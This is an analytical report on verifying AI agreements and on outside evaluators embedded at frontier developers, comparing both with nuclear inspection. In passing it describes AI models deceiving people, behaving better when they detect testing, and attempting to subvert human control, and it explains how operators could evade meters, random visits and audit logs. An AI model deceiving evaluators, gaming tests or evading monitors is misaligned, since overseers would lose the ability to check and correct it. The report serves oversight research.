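No treaty lets international inspectors into a frontier AI developer's offices or data centres. But outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, under terms the companies accepted voluntarily. Researchers have also proposed ways to check compliance with a future international agreement on AI. How much a developer is willing to show outsiders depends on what they could learn or copy during the visit.

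### What a developer would protect

Model weights are probably the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief who has them can run the model without training it. An inspector would learn nothing useful from seeing the weights on a screen; the danger is that someone copies the file. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent out of the building in about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Connecting an inspector's laptop to the wrong machine could therefore do more harm than letting the inspector look at the weights. The owner could never recall a stolen copy, and the thief could train away its safeguards, although the copy would lose commercial value as better models appeared.

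Inspectors are only one of the risks to the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cited a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. At that time no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

A single sentence can give away a training method. A rival who hears that a technique worked at full scale can skip the experiments that failed, even without seeing any code. An inspector could learn this from a wall chart, a planning document or a conversation over lunch, and nobody would know about the leak. The harm would be mainly commercial, though a hostile government could also use the knowledge to catch up, and would do so faster with copied code.

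Training data is too large for an inspector to absorb at a glance, so a list of its sources is more likely to leak. A rival could use that list to buy or collect the same material. If the developer paid experts to write some of the data, anyone who copied those files would get the experts' work directly. A list of sources could also help someone suing the developer, so a developer might call its data a trade secret partly to avoid embarrassment.

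An inspector walking through a data centre could see the type of chip, the number of racks and how the cables connect them, and a photograph would record all of it. Instruments could reveal more, since a continuous record of electricity use might show when a training run started, paused or failed. With this information, a competitor could estimate the size and date of the next model, and a saboteur could look for weak points. The chips are often less secret than a centrifuge, because several developers buy the same ones.

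Developers hold information about customers who have not agreed to any inspection. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary use might ask for transcripts of customers' conversations, which could contain medical questions or a company's source code. If the evaluator copied them as evidence, the customers would bear much of the harm, and the developer could lose them as customers. Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by reading transcripts of tests instead.

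Thieves may also target the inspectors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, described two attacks on it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it heavily. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

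A developer can keep the evidence on its own premises as a precaution. Anthropic gives visiting METR staff a workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the evidence through METR, but it may let the company see what the evaluators are reading.

### What an agreement might check

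*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways governments could detect a forbidden data centre or training run. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips designed to report their location or any forbidden use automatically.

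An agreement might also cover what a model can do and whether its developer follows safety rules. For each question, some kinds of evidence reveal less than others:

| Question | Least revealing evidence | What it could still give away | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a site hold? | A register of serial numbers, random counts and seals | The size of the site | The techniques are ordinary, but no AI treaty uses them |
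| Did a large training run take place? | Totals for power and network traffic, then a re-run of samples from a log | When the developer trains, and on what scale | Meters exist, while trusted re-running is a design |
| What can a model do? | Tests run inside the developer's own systems | The model's abilities and perhaps its reasoning | Yes, evaluators use it now |
| Did the developer follow its safety rules? | Checks of specific claims against internal records | Training methods, plans and past failures | Only in early pilots |

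### Counting the chips

Belfield proposed giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a register, with random audits to confirm that chips are where their owners say. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips were computing or to check every one. If a register listed 100,000 chips at a site and the owner had secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, a check of 300 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). Sealing a rack would save inspectors from having to count its chips again.

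A register of chips could be incomplete. Wasil and colleagues noted that a country could make its own chips or use older ones, and could hide a data centre by building it underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Even a perfect count at the declared sites would not reveal such a site, so inspectors would need satellites, customs records or informants to find it.

### Detecting a training run

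Governments have usually defined a large training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. By 2024, according to Belfield, 10^26 FLOP had become the threshold for extra scrutiny, and governments intended to raise it over time.

Inspectors could use a site's electricity consumption to check roughly how much computing it does. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. The site would use 140 megawatts and could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If inspectors could estimate its power use only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would take about 19 months to reach the same total. At a site of 1,000 megawatts, the owner could hide nearly 36,000 chips within the same margin, enough to finish in under three months. As with uranium accounts,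 the same percentage error lets an owner hide more at a larger site. Wasil and colleagues likewise expected energy monitoring to catch only large violations.

Power readings also do not show what the chips were doing, since a site that answers customers' questions all month could use as much electricity as one that trains a model. Network traffic might help distinguish the two, because chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, while chips serving different customers exchange less data. A counter on the cables could record the volume of traffic without its content. But the patterns overlap, because a model in reinforcement learning, a common form of training, spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks rather like serving customers.

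Belfield also described an idea that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the test reveals little about the owner's work. But a busy chip may be doing permitted work, so the test seems most useful for chips that the owner has declared idle.

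To check the training, inspectors could re-run part of it. The developer would keep a log of the weights at regular intervals and of the data and code used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random. For each one, a trusted machine would start from the earlier copy of the weights, repeat the computation and report only whether it arrived at the later copy. If the log were false for a tenth of the intervals, a sample of 29 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

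But this machine would have to hold the weights, the data and the code at once. The developer would have to be sure that it could not transmit them, and the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had rigged it to report a match. Rounding differs slightly between chips and between runs, so the machine would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. A training run the developer never logged would not be in the sample, just as undeclared feed never appears in an enrichment plant's books. Inspectors would still need the chip counts and power readings to judge whether the log accounted for all the computing the site had done.

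Wasil and colleagues thought that data centre inspections would probably have to rely on chips that record their own activity to detect forbidden training. They warned that methods built into chips might need more research and that nobody yet knew how well some of them would work in practice. Tests of finished models and visits to developers are much more developed because they need no new hardware.

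### Testing what a model can do

A tester can evaluate a model without having its weights, because the developer can run the model on its own computers while the tester sends it tasks and studies the answers. METR has published evaluations of this kind since March 2023, when it reported on GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, most of which it made with the developer's cooperation. It tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, both from China, without either company's involvement. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

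A model's output can itself be sensitive. Evaluators often want to see the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because this may reveal a plan to deceive. A competitor could use the same text to train its own model.

Testing the finished model also misses a good deal. Apollo Research, which evaluates whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst harm could happen inside the company before release. Much depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

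METR tried a broader assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Secrecy seems to have done little to limit the public report on whether AI agents inside these companies might act against them.

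### Checking whether a developer follows its rules

Checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules requires inspectors to read internal records and talk to staff, which exposes far more secrets than testing the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes narrowing the search with an approach modelled on auditing in other industries. The developer would make specific claims about safety, and evaluators would try to confirm or refute each one. Evaluators could then ask for the records relevant to a claim, and the developer would have grounds to refuse the rest.

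Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. She writes that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Even a good result on a safety test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it.

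The objection is stronger for some claims than for others. An evaluator could use records to check whether a company's monitors covered every internal use of a model, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the model has no hidden aims, however many documents they read. Cotra's point also counts against narrow access, because if nobody knows in advance which evidence matters, evaluators need freedom to look around.

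### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members may publish their findings on safety, and Anthropic has no veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but the company can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

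Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

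Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, whereas in October it described only narrow redactions. The study began two months before that announcement, so its terms may predate it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

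METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed another Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. The conclusion may have changed partly because the later review concerned how fast the company's research was going. Evidence about that consists largely of the computing and training details that competitors most want, so the least revealing evidence may not have been enough to answer the question.

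METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report did uncover something the public could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In private, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the private report did.

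METR also assessed the risk itself in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the danger of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's pledge in September with a similar one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than what Anthropic announced for METR:

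| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A few models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

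Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's plan to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo has also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell its team in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, under a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule protects a training method that someone mentions by accident, but it could also keep a safety failure that an employee reveals out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

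Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can see raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about internal models. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone beyond the company's managers will see them, though still within OpenAI's own structure.

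METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

He welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details.

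### Deadlines without penalties

The US government has encouraged these arrangements but has not required them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

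The accord is nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor hired by the company may also have a financial reason to please it. METR avoids that problem by taking no payment from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot.

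METR has access to Anthropic because the company invited it, whereas an IAEA inspector enters an enrichment plant because a state has accepted a legal duty under a treaty, and the agency's Board can report that state to the Security Council. In September, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company could withdraw the access whenever it liked, and that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to the industry to act as a bank supervisor would. METR has disclosed those ties. The October terms addressed part of this criticism by ruling out a veto over publication, but they gave METR no legal power over the company.

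A British parliamentary committee soon ran into the same limit. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about METR's study, asking on what basis the redactions had been made. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

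## Which parts of the enrichment settlements would work for AI?

Researchers who write about AI agreements borrow heavily from nuclear inspection. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often discussed the IAEA as a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, repeats the wording of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, which promises to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

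Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. Krawec rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible because anyone can build one without permission. Krawec gave a low rating to confidential lists of a data centre's hardware, modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants submit, because no central body exists to demand them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a place it suspects.

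*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) deals most directly with secrecy. Baker notes that states let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuges, and that the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count a missile's warheads under a soft cover that hid their design. He concludes that the secrecy problem in AI could become no worse than the one governments managed in nuclear arms control, if someone first develops secure ways to check AI chips.

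These authors mostly compare AI with nuclear inspection in general. The comparisons below with the 1983 Hexapartite terms and with Resende are this report's own, except those credited to a named author.

### The treaty that industry helped to leave without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no formal means of verification. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991, and Western governments learned its extent from defectors. A group of experts began studying ways to verify the convention in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001.

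Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied against a protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues also mention proprietary information, but give a second reason, that the protocol would not have worked. The American ambassador, Mahley, said a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

It is hard to tell which reason mattered more, since a government would rather say in public that a treaty is weak than that its companies dislike it. The two reasons also reinforce each other, because letting companies hide more under a protocol means inspectors can find less, which makes the protocol easier to call useless.

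Industrial secrecy does not always prevent inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can request a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. But AI is more like biology than chemistry in one respect. A laboratory can grow a large culture from a trace of bacteria, much as a thief can run a model from one copied file, so inspectors cannot rely on weighing what goes in and out. Belfield advises inspecting only the largest groups of chips and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

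### Measuring flows instead of machines

Enrichment plants keep their centrifuges secret but not their uranium. Data centres are nearly the reverse, because the chips are mostly standard products and the data passing through them are what each developer most wants to hide. Inspectors could therefore count the chips, but they would have to measure the flow of data without reading it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip or server. This is similar to how inspectors check the cylinders that enter and leave a cascade hall.

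Uranium that enters a plant must either come out or stay inside, but data can be copied and sent out while the original stays. If a data centre sends its customers 100 gigabits a second, a 2-terabyte file of model weights is about 0.006 percent of a month's traffic. The error that the IAEA expects in an enrichment plant's accounts is more than thirty times as large in percentage terms. A meter that only measured the amount of data would not detect the copy leaving, and if the owner encrypted the traffic, even a full recording might not reveal it.

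Inspectors could instead use the power a site draws to account for its computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a problem like that of understated capacity at a centrifuge plant. Chips never reach their theoretical speed, and developers commonly get about half of it in training. If an owner claimed to get 35 percent of that speed but actually got 50, 30 percent of the computing would be missing from the accounts.

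Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that inspectors should assume every owner is highly efficient, and help honest owners who fall short to catch up. For centrifuges this would have been unthinkable, because the IAEA would have been teaching one owner to match another's machines. The researchers accept that their proposal would transfer technology, but think the gains would be limited and that money could compensate for them.

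More precise meters would also reveal more about the developer's work. Urenco gave the IAEA a similar warning about instruments in New Mexico. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose an approach taken from the IAEA, in which inspectors read the devices on site while the owner watches, and the owner may open a random sample to look for hidden functions.

### A fixed number of short-notice visits

The Hexapartite terms limited the number of visits to the cascade halls each year. According to Baker, American and Russian arms treaties had quotas too, ranging from 10 to 28 inspections a year.

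At a data centre, inspectors could walk past the racks on an agreed route that avoids the offices, compare serial numbers with a register, check seals and look for undeclared cables. With two hours' notice, as in the cascade halls, an operator would not have time to remove thousands of chips, so such visits should work well for counting hardware.

Random visits would work badly for finding out what the chips are doing. Rearranged pipes take time to restore, but an operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds. If a run lasts 29 days and inspectors make twelve random visits a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is 63 percent (1 − (1 − 29/365)^12). Even then, the inspectors would see the same racks and hear the same fans as on any other day.

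The visits would therefore need something like the daily mailbox declarations at an enrichment plant. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this for AI. Devices on the network record evidence of each job, and the verifier later checks random samples from records that the operator can no longer change. The operator can still lie, but must do so before knowing which records the verifier will check.

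*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using live video inspections to confirm where exported chips are, because they are cheaper than visits. The paper notes that video is less reliable than a visit and would need protection against faking. An employee carrying the camera could also misrepresent its location, and the Americans who studied cascade access in 1981 rejected a similar idea for that reason.

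### Covering only named parts

Covering the centrifuges at Resende while leaving the pipes visible worked because the inspectors' main question was about the pipes. For AI, the parties would similarly have to decide before an inspection began which evidence to hide and which to show. For instance, they could hide the training code but show which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips.

Software can protect secrets in a way that a panel cannot. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a human inspector may remember anything seen on a visit, while both sides can check a program line by line to make sure it keeps and sends only the agreed result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a check on private data from more than one organisation.

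The result has to be short. A yes or no reveals almost nothing, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some training data. The go/no-go test for HEU in the cascade halls likewise gave only a yes or no.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further by describing an AI system that would read the sensitive material and report only a harmless conclusion. It estimates that such a system is one to four years away. Both sides would have to trust the AI system, which is much harder to check than a short program.

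Harack adds that AI inspectors have secrets to protect too, a problem that enrichment inspectors hardly faced. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the test can train the model to pass it.

A powerful state might also break in. Harack thinks confidential computing, the hardware protection these checks rely on, is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Harack describes an alternative, a neutral data centre that both sides guard, but nobody has built one.

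The other danger is that the owner hides too much. Members of the public reading METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic were in the same position as inspectors facing Brazil's original panels, although METR had seen the evidence.

### Accepting old sites and changing new ones

If Brazil really kept its panels on the first module at Resende in return for redesigning later ones, the deal avoided a fight over existing machines.

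Governments could treat data centres the same way. They could let owners keep their existing chips, with meters and network recorders attached from outside, and require built-in reporting only in new chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think some external devices could be fitted to existing hardware, while relying on built-in features might mean replacing insecure chips.

Exempting old equipment may suit AI better than it suited enrichment. Belfield writes that advanced chips fall behind within years or even months, so developers would replace the exempted ones anyway. A centrifuge can run for decades, so its exemption lasts much longer.

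An owner could defeat the arrangement by buying a huge stock of old chips just before the deadline. Better training methods would make that stock more useful each year. An exemption would be safer if it listed the chips by serial number and ended on a fixed date, which the reported terms at Resende apparently did not do.

### The same terms for everyone

Equal terms made it easier for centrifuge owners to admit inspectors, and AI has few enough leading developers to try the same approach. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten companies, while the Hexapartite project had to satisfy six governments. Each AI developer now negotiates its own terms with outside assessors, so a company that shows more than its rivals takes an extra risk.

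The countries with the strongest AI companies would probably have to accept inspection first. According to Baker, the nuclear-weapon states offered to put their own commercial plants under safeguards, which was reportedly critical in calming other countries' fears of a commercial disadvantage. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, also suggests this. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

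The bargain would not work if a strong competitor stayed outside the agreement. Belfield thinks an AI agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Developers inside such an agency could say, as Urenco did in 2009, that inspectors visit them and not their rivals.

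Identical terms can affect AI developers unequally. Enrichment companies all sold the same product and hid much the same thing, but AI developers can have different secrets. A rule that developers must disclose their total computing would do little harm to a company whose advantage lies in its data, but much more to one that has found a way to train with fewer chips.

### Designing for inspection

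A data centre that followed the principles in the IAEA's guide for enrichment plants might have a separate power supply for its AI chips, since Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that cooling and other equipment add to the error when they share a meter with the chips. It might also have a single monitored link to the outside, serial numbers that inspectors can read from the aisle, and a locked room for a computer that both sides trust. Most of these features would be cheap to include in a new building but expensive to add to a finished one.

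But the IAEA wrote its guide after decades of inspecting centrifuge plants. Nobody yet knows what an AI agreement would check, so a builder could prepare for the wrong inspection. With features built into chips, a state may also suspect that the supplier has left a way in for spies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for such chips.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can easily extend. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and states accepted more intrusive inspections as they got used to the earlier ones. For data centres, this favours simple features that would be useful under almost any rule, such as power meters and readable serial numbers.

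### Time, ownership and the thing to be checked

Critics of the nuclear comparison most often point out that AI models can be copied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone with access to model weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Chips cannot be copied, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues find computing the easiest AI resource to account for, because it needs specialised equipment that takes up a lot of space, while data and algorithms take up almost none. Inspectors could therefore borrow nuclear accounting for the chips, but not for the models.

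AI secrets may also lose their value sooner. A good centrifuge design stays valuable for decades, whereas an AI training method may be worth hiding for only months, though there is little evidence on how long. If the period is short, evaluators could seal sensitive evidence and publish it six months later. This would not have helped Urenco, but it could satisfy a developer that mainly fears being copied by rivals. Delayed publication would not suit model weights or dangerous biological knowledge, and it would come too late to stop the release of an unsafe model.

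The short period also makes slow negotiation a bigger problem. The centrifuges still needed inspecting after a decade of argument about access to the cascade halls. An AI agreement that took as long could regulate equipment that nobody uses any longer.

The governments backing the enrichment companies had also already promised by treaty to accept inspection. Most AI developers are private companies that no such treaty covers, so they can still refuse inspection altogether.

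Governments could use the supply of chips to put some pressure on countries to accept inspection. Belfield proposes refusing advanced chips to countries that do not, and points out that only one to three companies in the world can do many of the steps in chipmaking. For the nuclear equipment that suppliers control, the number of manufacturers ranges from 6 to 59. Refusing chips might persuade governments to negotiate, but it would also give excluded countries a strong reason to make their own.

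The most serious difference is that hiding an AI developer's secrets could also hide the evidence inspectors need. An inspector can find out whether an enrichment plant makes highly enriched uranium without understanding its rotors. But if an agreement forbids models that deceive people, the evidence may be in the model's weights, training data and private reasoning, which are the developer's main secrets.

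### The case for taking encouragement

Governments once considered centrifuge halls too sensitive for any foreigner to enter, but later admitted inspectors on limited terms. According to a 1998 IAEA report quoted by Baker, there had been no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970, and no inspected government had complained of one. Baker also found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. If states could accept inspections of technology that helps to make bombs, companies should be able to accept inspections of chips that they buy from the same suppliers.

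The record is good but less conclusive than it sounds. The IAEA was reporting on itself, and Iran has since complained repeatedly about leaks. If no state tried to divert uranium from an inspected plant, inspections may have deterred states from trying, or states may have preferred to cheat elsewhere. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* blames this failure partly on the IAEA's focus on individual plants. Inspectors could likewise protect every secret at declared data centres and still miss an undeclared data centre.

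Baker's optimism also depends on methods for checking chips without exposing secrets, which did not exist in 2023. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues still expected that a determined state could get around technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though it was unclear how well these would work.

### The case that the comparison misleads

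*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspection depends on things that can be counted or measured, such as centrifuges, isotopes and traces of uranium, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Someone testing a very capable AI system may also need to be as capable as the system, whereas an IAEA inspector does not need to match the capabilities of a plant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that no method of studying a model's inner workings yet gives evidence that all experts would accept.

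If this is right, the enrichment settlements could do harm by making a weak inspection look credible. A developer could offer escorted visits, sealed racks and a count of its chips, all of which have good nuclear precedents, and the public might wrongly conclude that someone had checked the model.

Belfield's partial answer is that although a finished model is intangible, training one takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can observe much as they observe enrichment. Physical inspection could therefore help verify an agreement that limits the size of training runs or the number of chips at a site. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows governments which nuclear methods not to copy.

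That answer holds for rules about computing but not for rules about how a model behaves. It also depends on the amount of computing remaining a fair guide to how dangerous a model is. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss the model.
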